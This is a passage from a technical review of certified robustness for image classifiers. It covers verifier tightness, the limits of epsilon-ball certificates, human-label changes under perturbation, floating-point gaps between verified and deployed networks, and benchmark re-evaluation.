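De Palma and colleagues measured each of their networks in three ways. The middle method uses the better of the IBP and CROWN bounds, without splitting. The table gives certified accuracy for the networks they trained with MTL-IBP. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset | ε | IBP alone | IBP or CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
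| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN verifies 5,135 images that IBP cannot, and branch and bound verifies another 1,189. At 8/255, CROWN verifies no more images than IBP, and branch and bound adds only 80. The weight given to the IBP loss in training probably explains much of this difference. At 8/255 the IBP loss had half of the total weight, so training kept the boxes narrow. At 2/255 it had 0.4%, which left the network with wide boxes and just enough regularity for a more precise verifier to succeed. De Palma and colleagues say that a less precise verifier calls for a larger weight on the IBP loss, so researchers have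 to choose the network and its verifier together.

A weak verifier can also rank networks in the wrong order. At 2/255, the 2018 network of Gowal and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 44.12% with IBP alone, while the MTL-IBP network has 0%. With the strongest verifier that each team used, the MTL-IBP network is ahead, at 63.24% to 50.02%. It also has much better clean accuracy.

The same can happen with CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues retrained four published methods in their own software to check that it reproduced earlier results. They attacked each network and then verified it with CROWN only. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The undecided images are those that survived the attack but CROWN could not verify.

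| Training method | Correct unaltered | Survived attack | Proved by CROWN | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 57.50% | 53.21% | 429 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 57.82% | 53.97% | 385 |
| SABR | 79.66% | 64.06% | 46.29% | 1,777 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 68.76% | 50.09% | 1,867 |

The two older methods score best in the CROWN column. However, the IBP network's true robust accuracy cannot exceed 57.50%, because the attack succeeded on the rest of the test set. De Palma and colleagues needed branch and bound to prove a robust accuracy of 63.24% for a network trained with the same MTL-IBP settings. Their network is therefore more robust on this test set than the retrained IBP network, whatever better attacks or verifiers later show.

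### Vulnerable or merely unproved?

The retrained MTL-IBP network's true robust error is between 31.24% and 49.91%, and the 1,867 undecided images account for the whole gap. CROWN's verified error is much too high if most of these images are robust, but close to the true error if most are vulnerable, which would mean the attack was too weak.

Later proofs have often shown that undecided images were robust. In De Palma and colleagues' network, 1,189 images that CROWN could not prove robust turned out to be robust. If the retrained network is similar, branch and bound would prove about 1,200 of its 1,867 undecided images robust and leave fewer than 700 undecided. This is an estimate, since Kaulen and colleagues did not run a complete verifier on the retrained network.

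A benchmark from the verification competition gives a more direct test, because its designers selected images that were hard to decide. According to Ladner and colleagues, it uses two small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1/255. The designers removed every image that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and every image that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. They kept 100 of the remaining images for each network. On the 2024 version, Zhou and colleagues report that branch and bound proved 59% of the cases and that their added constraints raised this to 61%. Most of the cases were therefore robust, and the other 39% remain undecided.

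Zhou and colleagues also applied several verifiers to the same small convolutional networks and listed an upper bound on the certified accuracy any verifier could reach. On one MNIST network, certified accuracy rose from 71.0% to 76.0%, with an upper bound of 76.5%, so almost every image that the older verifier had left undecided turned out to be robust. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the best combination raised certified accuracy from 47.0% to only 51.5%, with an upper bound of 65.0%. The remaining 13.5 points could be robust images, vulnerable images or both.

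Some undecided images are vulnerable, though. On the small MNIST networks for which Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each image was robust, 16% of the images that PGD and an older verifier had left undecided at an epsilon of 0.1 were vulnerable, as were 42% of those left undecided at 0.4.

Projecting the results for settled images onto those still open would also be risky. Verifiers tend to prove the images with large margins first. An image whose smallest margin in the ball is close to zero is hard to prove if that margin is positive and can be hard to attack if it is negative. The images that both a strong attack and a long verification leave unsettled probably have smallest margins concentrated near zero, where the proportion of vulnerable images may be quite different.

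For a single image, only an adversarial example or a complete proof can settle whether the network is robust. The competition scores verifiers by a similar standard. Ladner and colleagues explain that the correct answers are generally unknown in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

Researchers could estimate the true robust error on a whole test set without settling every image. They could draw 100 of the 1,867 undecided images at random and run a complete verifier on each until it finished. By Hoeffding's inequality, the vulnerable share of the sample would be within 13.6 percentage points of the share among all 1,867, with 95% confidence. That is about 250 images either way, so the range for the true robust error would shrink from 18.7 points to about five. The difficulty is that the verifier must finish on every image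 in the sample. Dropping the slow ones could bias the estimate, because they may be the most likely to be vulnerable.

### The price of a better measurement

Tighter verification takes a lot of computation even for networks trained to make it easier. For the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected at an epsilon of 2/255, α,β-CROWN took an average of 47 seconds per image on a modern data-centre graphics card. At that rate, verifying one network on the 10,000 test images takes more than five days. Their IBP-trained networks took about seven seconds per image at the same epsilon.

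Kaulen and colleagues argue that research on certified training should aim for networks that take little compute to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust. They point out that the current approach favours groups with large computing budgets, and they found that much shorter limits were enough to tell good training settings from bad ones. Short limits are reasonable for choosing between networks during development, but measuring how robust the chosen network is still requires a strong verifier, because one that uses little compute may leave thousands of images undecided.

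A system that checks its answers at run time and must respond within a fraction of a second cannot wait 47 seconds for a proof. Its users need the certified rate for the verifier it will run, even if another verifier gives tighter bounds. For the MTL-IBP network with a certified accuracy of 63.24% under a tighter verifier, an IBP check at 2/255 would certify none of the correct answers on the CIFAR-10 test set.

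## The case that certified error says little about security

A stronger verifier brings the verified error closer to the true robust error, but both rates cover only changes inside the epsilon ball. Someone who runs a classifier is more broadly concerned with whether its answers are safe to act on while an attacker is trying to fool it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that today's certificates do little to establish this. They fear that certificates offer "more security theater than actual security" and that users who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other defences.

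### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that the network puts in a different class. Papers usually describe it as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is the same thing only if the network classifies the input correctly. If the network is wrong, perhaps because an attacker has already altered the input, the nearest change of class may be to the right answer. A certificate alone therefore doesn't show whether the answer is right or whether anyone has tampered with the input. Their example is a classifier that, like the program that always answers "frog", gives every input the same class and gets a certificate every time.

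This is a sound objection to treating a run-time certificate as evidence of a correct answer, but it does not apply to verified error, which counts every wrong answer on the test set as an error, certified or not. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the usual description holds in academic papers that assume the true class is known.

After deployment nobody has the labels, so users need to know what share of the certified answers is correct. Verified error does not determine that share. The 2018 CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues had correct, certified answers for 3,204 test images and wrong answers for 5,051. The published rates allow the share to be anywhere from 39%, if the verifier could certify every wrong answer, to 100%, if it could certify none. Researchers could find the true share by also running the verifier on the misclassified images, which isn't necessary for calculating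 verified error.

### Certificates for attacked inputs

Cullen and colleagues' result can be true even though Mangal and colleagues prove that an input certified at run time is not an adversarial example. Such a certificate shows only that the network would have given the original input the same answer, and only if the attacker moved it by at most epsilon. The network may have misclassified the original too, in which case the certified answer is wrong but the attack did not cause the error. Cullen and colleagues also allow for changes larger than epsilon.

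Certificates do force an attacker to make a larger change. If the network classifies the original image correctly but gives the altered image a certified wrong answer, the attacker must have changed at least one pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. If the verifier also certifies the original, the $\epsilon$-balls around the two images cannot overlap, because the network would have to give any shared point two different classes. The attacker must then have changed some value by more than $2\epsilon$.

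That may not be much of an obstacle. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered CIFAR-10 images by more than epsilon while keeping them natural-looking, and tested them on networks trained with CROWN-IBP at 8/255. On nine small networks, the verifier certified a correct answer for an average of 27.9% of the natural images and a wrong answer for 33.1% of the altered ones. On eight larger networks, the averages were 28.8% and 32.7%. Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificates are still technically correct, since no image within epsilon of the altered one gets a different answer.

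Some of those wrong answers may have little to do with the attack. Networks of this kind misclassify about half of the natural CIFAR-10 images, and the averages don't show how many of the altered images were misclassified before the attack.

The size of a certificate is not a reliable way to detect an altered image either. Ghiasi and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a certified radius from how strongly the results agree. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger average radii than the natural ones at all four noise levels (for example, 0.65 versus 0.47). On ImageNet, the averages were almost equal at the lowest noise level and smaller for the altered images at the other two.

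Cullen and colleagues conclude that a user can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. Even that is doubtful when the verifier is incomplete. For the MTL-IBP network trained at 2/255, the IBP check certifies none of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a missing certificate provides no information about any particular image.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where no adversarial example exists. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, presents an attack that uses certificates this way and finds smaller adversarial examples than comparable attacks. They therefore want only people with trusted access to the model to see its certificates. With IBP, hiding the certificates helps only if the weights are secret too, because anyone with the weights can compute the bounds.

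### Changes outside the ball

The epsilon ball limits how much each pixel value can change, but not how many values can change. Many ordinary alterations change some values by more than that limit. A sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph affects only 75 of its 3,072 values, but it can turn black pixels white. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn the edge of a stroke from nearly white to nearly black. Brightening a photograph by 10% of the full range changes most values by about 25/255 without changing what it shows. All three changes fall outside a ball of radius 8/255, so a certificate for that ball does not cover them.

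Mangal and colleagues list attacks of this kind that researchers have demonstrated:

- Eyeglasses and T-shirts fooled facial recognition systems.
- Patches made the vision system of an autonomous vehicle read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.
- Web content made an ad blocker treat an advertisement as ordinary content.

None of these attackers had to keep their changes within epsilon. The epsilon ball also assumes an attacker who is too powerful in one way, because someone with a sticker cannot adjust every pixel of the camera's image separately. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge both complaints.

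Even among simple measures of distance, a certificate for one gives limited protection under another. Cullen and colleagues give a general formula for this protection, and the $\ell_\infty$ ball is an easy case. The $\ell_2$ length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a ball of radius 8/255, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74 and stays inside, but changing a single value by 9/255 gives a length of only 0.035 and falls outside. A certificate at 8/255 therefore rules out all $\ell_2$ attacks only up to a length of 0.031. Longer attacks may succeed, though the formula does not show that any do.

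Mangal and colleagues defend robustness within the ball as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. An attacker who can alter an image file freely can also make changes within 2/255, so a network that fails against those changes is not secure. Meeting the requirement does not show that the network is secure against larger changes. But the requirement is a minimum only for systems whose attackers can edit the input digitally. A network could withstand every sticker attack and still fail inside the ball, and someone who faces only sticker attacks might reasonably prefer it.

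Their other reply is that methods developed for the ball extend to other kinds of image change. For example, rotations of an image by up to ten degrees differ only in the angle. A verifier can bound the angle, compute the range of each pixel over all permitted angles, and pass those ranges through the network with IBP. The soundness proof for IBP holds for any starting box, so nothing else has to change. The box also contains many images that are not rotations of the original, which makes the bounds looser.

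The same idea works for stickers. If the sticker's position is known, IBP can let the pixels under it range from 0 to 1 and keep all others fixed. A 5 by 5 sticker has 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, so 784 runs of IBP would cover them all. Whether the bounds would be tight enough depends on the network, which would probably need training for this purpose. Published verified error rates for the $\ell_\infty$ ball can't be used to predict the result.

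Cullen and colleagues also want certificates for a wider range of threats. They disagree with Mangal and colleagues mainly about how much current certificates are worth.

### Labels that change inside the ball

The ball can also be too large. The theorem that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack assumes that the true label is the same throughout the ball. At an epsilon of 0.4 on MNIST, an attacker can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which is enough to draw a different digit.

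Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to change which digit people see in an image while keeping the alterations within the limit. For each of 100 random test digits, a program found a similar image of another digit, shifted or rotated it slightly to fit, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original.

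| How the digits were altered | ε | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| By a program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| By a program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

By contrast, all the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labellers' answers only 63% of the time. On the fifty digits altered by hand, it agreed with the labellers 12% of the time, which is too far below the certified lower limit of 87% for chance to explain, even with so few images. The certificates are valid, because the network does keep its answer throughout the ball, but this means it must make a mistake wherever the correct answer changes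 inside the ball.

The best networks now have a certified accuracy of about 94% on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3. If the true labels of 21% of the digits can change within that epsilon, at least 15% of the digits have both a certificate and a point in the ball where the certified answer is wrong. This estimate is rough because the 21% figure comes from only 100 images.

Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the program's successful alterations at 0.3, an ordinary network's labels matched the human labellers' 33% of the time, while those of a network trained on PGD examples at 0.3 never did. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with features that predict the label in the dataset without defining it. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts an eight in MNIST fairly well. If the pixels are pure black and white, no change of up to 0.4 can alter that count, so a network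 that relies on it can be very robust and still give the old label to a digit that has been redrawn as a different one. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, but networks trained against large perturbations still matched people's labels less often than an ordinary network did.

There is similar evidence for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained network, which withstood the attack on 73.71% of the test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. An image counted as still fitting its original label if two of the four gave that label or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this test, 727 images no longer fitted their label. For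 39% of these, most of the people gave the same label as the network.

Those 727 images are 7.3% of the test set. The ReLU networks described earlier have a certified accuracy of about 36% at this epsilon, and the images could invalidate at most 7.3 points of that if they were the only ones whose label can change. There may be more, because AutoAttack is designed to fool the network, not to change what people see. The study also used only three human labellers, all from the research team. If the study is roughly right, a certified accuracy above 93% at 8/255 would include certificates for wrong answers.

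Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes two more images altered by at most 8/255. A lecture audience agreed with the network that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. However, the audience chose from a short list of classes, and two images are only anecdotal evidence.

People can notice a change without seeing a different class. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people in its trials readily noticed changes of 8/255 but often missed smaller ones. Calling everything in the 8/255 ball imperceptible is therefore misleading. A certificate is still useful for a photograph of a frog with visible noise, as long as the photograph still shows a frog.

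A region that matched human judgement would be better than a ball, but Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can specify one formally. A second network could judge whether two images show the same thing. But an attacker might fool both networks at once, and certificates that relied on the second would be unsound.

Tramèr and colleagues criticize the ball but prove something similar. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With such a distance, one could build a perfect classifier from one labelled example per class by giving each new input the label of the nearest example. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

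This result rules out a perfect measure of similarity, but a certificate needs only a region in which the label stays the same. A smaller epsilon makes that condition easier to meet, since the ball at 2/255 lies inside the ball at 8/255, but it also leaves more attacks outside the ball. If some harmless changes are larger than some changes that alter the label, no single epsilon can include all of the former and exclude all of the latter.

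### Natural corruption and shifted data

Images also change without an attacker, for example through blur, sensor noise or different lighting. Mangal and colleagues mention better performance on unfamiliar data as a side benefit of robustness in the ball. Mao and colleagues tested certified networks on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption, and CIFAR-10-C, its CIFAR-10 counterpart. None of the networks was trained on these corruptions.

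Certified training did better than ordinary training against blur, noise and pixelation, but worse when brightness or contrast changed. Mao and colleagues suggest that it helps when the corrupted image stays close to the original, whereas a change in brightness moves the whole image far outside the ball. On MNIST-C, certified training did better than adversarial training when only the outlines of the digits remained, but worse when a stripe crossed the image.

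A network's rank in certified accuracy was a poor predictor of its rank on corrupted images. Verified error rates are therefore little help in choosing between two certified networks for use in fog or poor light.

The measure that Mao and colleagues use also favours certified networks, because it divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones, and a network with low clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary seven-layer network has a clean accuracy of 91.27%, while the IBP network trained at 8/255 has 48.51%. Even if corruption did not lower the IBP network's accuracy, the ordinary network would be right more often if it kept 54% of its own. To beat the MTL-IBP network trained at 2/255 in the same way, it would have to keep 87%.

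These experiments measure accuracy, not certificates. A run-time check could still certify answers on corrupted images, and each certificate would be valid for the ball around the corrupted image. But the clean test set gives no estimate of how many answers would be certified or how many of those would be correct.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Cullen and colleagues argue that an organisation that trusts its certificates may see no need for other security measures. They compare certificates with differential privacy, a method that limits what published data can reveal about individuals, and whose promise of protection can become advertising. They consider the objection that any certificate improves security a little, but answer that a false sense of security could divert attention from other safeguards. The comparison makes the worry plausible, but it does not show how people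 who use certified models behave. An experiment could test this by describing the same certified network to different groups of operators in different words, then recording which other defences each group keeps.

To measure label changes, researchers could repeat the study by Tramèr and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. They would need more labellers from outside the research team, and images altered to change what people see. Running certified networks on those images would show how often a certified answer is wrong. If this almost never happened at 2/255, researchers would have much stronger grounds for applying the theorem about accuracy under attack at that size.

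Researchers could also test whether the ball is a useful first step. They could take ordinary, adversarially trained and certified networks with similar clean accuracy and attack them all with stickers, rotations and changes in lighting. If networks with lower verified error also withstood these attacks better, verified error would be useful evidence about threats it does not cover. The results on corrupted images give some reason to doubt that they would, but random corruption is a different test from a deliberate attack.

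Records of attacks on systems in use would show how often real attacks fall within the ball that a certificate covers. For each incident, investigators could measure the largest change to any pixel value and check whether a certificate at the usual epsilon would have ruled out the attack. Lower verified error could prevent many incidents if most attackers made small changes throughout a digital file, but it would prevent few if nearly all of them used stickers, rotations or other large changes.

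## Whether the proof covers the program that runs

An attack can succeed inside the epsilon ball even when the proof is correct, because the proof may be about a different function from the one the computer evaluates. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, with exact sums and products. The deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which hold a limited number of digits, so it rounds the result of almost every operation.

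Double precision keeps 53 binary digits. Between $2^{53}$ and $2^{54}$ it can store only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds $2^{53}+1$ to $2^{53}$. As a result,

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, so the sum can depend on the order of the terms. A unit connected to every value of a CIFAR-10 image adds 3,072 products, in an order that depends on the software. *TAO* (2025) lists summation order, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling as reasons deployed networks do not always reproduce their outputs exactly.

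### What outward rounding covers

An IBP program rounds too, so its limits can be slightly too narrow. For example, the range from 1 to the next number that double precision can store, $1 + 2^{-52}$, has its centre at $1 + 2^{-53}$, which the computer rounds to 1. Adding the radius, $2^{-53}$, to this rounded centre gives 1 again after rounding, so the computed upper limit is 1 instead of $1 + 2^{-52}$.

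With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so each computed range contains the exact one and the soundness proof for IBP holds on a real computer. This rounding widens the range slightly at each operation.

The range also contains the deployed program's output if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and at the same precision. This follows because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Write $\mathrm{fl}$ for the program's rounding, and let $a$ lie between $l_a$ and $u_a$ and $b$ between $l_b$ and $u_b$. Then

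$$\mathrm{down}(l_a + l_b) \le \mathrm{fl}(a + b) \le \mathrm{up}(u_a + u_b),$$

and the same argument works for products and for every later step.

The guarantee can fail if the verifier and the program do the arithmetic in different orders. In double precision, evaluating $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right with interval arithmetic gives the range from 0 to 2, which contains both possible answers, 0 and 1. If the verifier subtracts first, it gets exactly 1 without rounding, but a program that works from left to right returns 0. The guarantee can also fail if the verifier uses more precision than the program. Double precision gives 1 for $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ in any order, but a program in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, can return 0.

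IBP also bounds an activation function by applying it to the two ends of a range. This assumes that the function never decreases, which rounding can make false. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, a common substitute for the sigmoid. In single precision its value is 0.9375 at 15 but about 0.93749994 at 15.000003. For a range that starts at 15, IBP would compute a lower limit of 0.9375, and the program's output can fall below it. Rounding that limit down does not help, because 15/16 is exactly 0.9375. The verifier has to bound the addition and the division separately. ReLU avoids the problem because it involves no rounding.

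### Three kinds of numerical failure

Many verifiers compute in floating point without tracking the rounding error. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on small PGD-trained networks at an epsilon of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They took 32 certified test images from each dataset and dimmed each one until the verifier only just certified it. They found the worst point in the ball around each dimmed image and made random changes to it of up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to try to change the program's answer. The table shows how many of the 32 images in each dataset this worked on, for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch.

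| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded, including 32 with Winograd, a faster method with larger rounding errors. The experiment does not separate rounding in the verifier from rounding in the network, and either could change the result when the margin is this small. CROWN certified 29 of the original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its looser bounds need a larger margin. But CROWN did give false certificates for a network that Jia and Rinard had designed to cause them.

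A solver can also be badly wrong about the real-valued network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network in which two huge numbers cancel and leave 1, much as in the example above. The deployed program computes this correctly, but the solver can lose the 1. The researchers tried 8,500 settings of the network with three solvers behind MIPVerify, and every solver wrongly reported that the network was robust in every setting.

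They then used this network as a hidden switch inside an MNIST classifier. MIPVerify reported an error of 4.38% at an epsilon of 0.1, the same as Tjeng and colleagues had found for the unmodified classifier. The true robust error was 100%, because brightening one corner pixel by about 0.05 changed every prediction. The supposedly complete verifier had reported a "verified" error below the true one, which a sound verifier cannot do.

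Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors can issue false certificates if the deployed network rounds. The certifier of Tobler and colleagues calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network also uses real arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) altered the weights of three networks so that their rounding errors grew about a millionfold while their real-valued outputs barely changed. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier certified 9,549 test digits, and for 24 of them (0.25%) Murray found an image within the certified radius that the program classified differently. The share was 2.5% for FashionMNIST and 7.9% for CIFAR-10. The true shares may be higher, since the search could miss false certificates.

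Murray also cites networks whose behavior depends on details of the environment they run in, such as precision or order of summation. A verifier that analyzes only the real-valued function cannot detect this dependence.

### How often ordinary certificates fail

Most of these failures needed a network designed to mislead the verifier or an image adjusted to the edge of what the verifier could certify. Murray ran the same search on the three networks before altering them, at their usual $\ell_2$ radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, and found no false certificates among more than 20,000 certified test images. A separate search found false certificates for all three networks, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, around points very close to where the predicted class changes.

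*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports a much higher rate. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, a mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 unaltered test digits, or 15.8%. β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method behind α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 on a specially constrained network with a single hidden unit.

These percentages are not failure rates for published certificates, because Jin and colleagues chose a separate radius for each digit. They moved the digit in steps of $10^{-5}$ until the network's classification changed, then ran the verifier at exactly that distance. A published rate uses one epsilon for all images, so an error this small matters only for images whose distance from the nearest change of class is almost exactly epsilon. If the distances for 10,000 images were spread evenly over a range of length 1, on average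 0.2 images would lie within $10^{-5}$ of any given epsilon.

Rounding in the distance calculation also inflated the attacks' success rate. When Jin and colleagues repeated the test on linear classifiers for MNIST with a guaranteed upper limit on the distance, the highest success rate for any pair of digits fell from 23.24% to 0.16%.

Rounding probably changes the verified error of an ordinary single-precision network by less than one image in 10,000. The evidence is indirect for IBP-trained convolutional networks, because Murray and Jin and colleagues tested fully connected networks with $\ell_2$ balls. Rounding errors are much larger at lower precision. Rounding poses little risk to a team that certifies a network it trained itself, but someone who accepts a stranger's network because a verifier approved it could be accepting one built to exploit the verifier.

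### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to verify at a slightly larger epsilon than the one claimed. But Jia and Rinard warn that no fixed margin is safe for every network, and Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was too large by more than 0.1.

Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. This left the MNIST classifier's accuracy unchanged and disabled the hidden switch in about half of cases. In a case they selected where the switch still worked, the verifier exposed it on 98.3% of the test images. The defence requires little computation, but they offer it only against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

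Murray calculates the necessary allowance for each network and image. The calculation starts from a standard limit on the rounding error in a sum of $n$ products. Apart from a tiny term for numbers near zero,

$$\Big|\mathrm{fl}\Big(\sum_j w_j z_j\Big) - \sum_j w_j z_j\Big| \le \big((1+u)^n - 1\big)\sum_j |w_j z_j|,$$

where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in single precision. For 3,072 products the factor in front is about 0.00018. The limit holds for every order of summation, so the verifier does not need to know which order the program uses.

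Carrying these errors through the layers gives a limit $E_{\text{centre}}$ on how far rounding can shift a margin at the original image, and a limit $E_{\text{ball}}$ that holds everywhere in the ball. If $\hat m$ is the margin that the program computes at the original image and $L$ limits how fast the real-valued margin can change, the image is certified when

$$\hat m - L\epsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0$$

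for every rival class. The check rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found. It can also use measurements from running the network on the original image in double precision, which often show that the rounding errors are smaller than the worst case.

Murray compared the results with those from DeepPoly, which can also account for rounding. The table gives certified accuracy. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits.

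| Dataset | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, single precision | Same, with measurements | DeepPoly, real arithmetic | DeepPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
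| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The comparison favors DeepPoly, because its columns cover a smaller set of image changes and include only part of the rounding in single precision. DeepPoly's losses are still much larger, because it adds an allowance for rounding to every product in its analysis and these allowances compound through the network.

On CIFAR-10, accounting for rounding raises Murray's verified error from 64.05% to 83.04%, or to 72.48% with measurements. The lost certificates may still be true. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while the allowance for an attack, $L\epsilon$, grows with $\epsilon$. CIFAR-10 images are large vectors and $\epsilon$ is small here, so the worst-case rounding term is about as large as the allowance.

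The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. Its theory is machine-checked, but the Python program that applies it is not. It covers fully connected networks under standard rounding rules, but not yet merged operations or special hardware. In half precision, with 11 binary digits, it certifies nothing on any of the networks.

Another option is to verify the network for one named environment. Jia and Rinard suggest that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. A new library or graphics card may then require new certificates. Zombori and colleagues point out that if the program adds terms in parallel, the number of possible orders can be exponential. The certificate has to hold for all of them. Engineers can force a fixed order, but according to *TAO* this slows the program and takes considerable work.

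The most literal approach is to verify the program's code. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot still call the gap between soundness in theory and in implementation significant.

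Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition unless they overflow. Many phones and cars already run quantized networks, which use integers with few bits to save time and energy. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) adapted IBP to these networks. After each sum, such a network multiplies by a constant, rounds down and cuts off values that are too large. None of these steps reverses the order of two numbers, so IBP can apply them to both limits. The ball also contains a finite number of integer inputs, which allowed Lechner and colleagues to build a complete verifier that runs on a graphics card.

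The proof has to be about the quantized network. Lechner and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks verified in floating point became vulnerable after quantization. Converting a trained network to integers usually lowers its accuracy, and including the rounding in training can reduce that loss. But Lechner and colleagues found that low precision makes IBP training harder.

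## Whether published certified rates mean what reports say

Even when the proofs cover the deployed program, a published rate depends on dozens of training settings, the verifier, its time limit and the images used for tuning. Results tables rarely have room for all these details, and papers often omit them when copying each other's rates. Two large re-evaluations have tested how much of the reported progress remains when every training method is treated equally.

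### Equal tuning for old and new methods

Researchers who propose a training method seldom rerun competing methods, because training and verification take so much computation. Mao and colleagues point out that these researchers quote published rates instead, even when the verifier and time limit differ. They also found that researchers do too little tuning of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the weight on the IBP loss.

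For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues put six certified training methods into one program, with the same seven-layer network and the same verification for all. The program first tries IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds. If these fail, the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB runs for up to 1,000 seconds on the image. Mao and colleagues also fixed two faults in how earlier programs handled batch normalization, which rescales the values in a layer using statistics of the current batch of images. Some programs computed these statistics from only part of a batch, and some changed them several times before updating the weights once.

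The table compares IBP's certified accuracy with that of the best of four newer methods in each setting. The leads are in percentage points.

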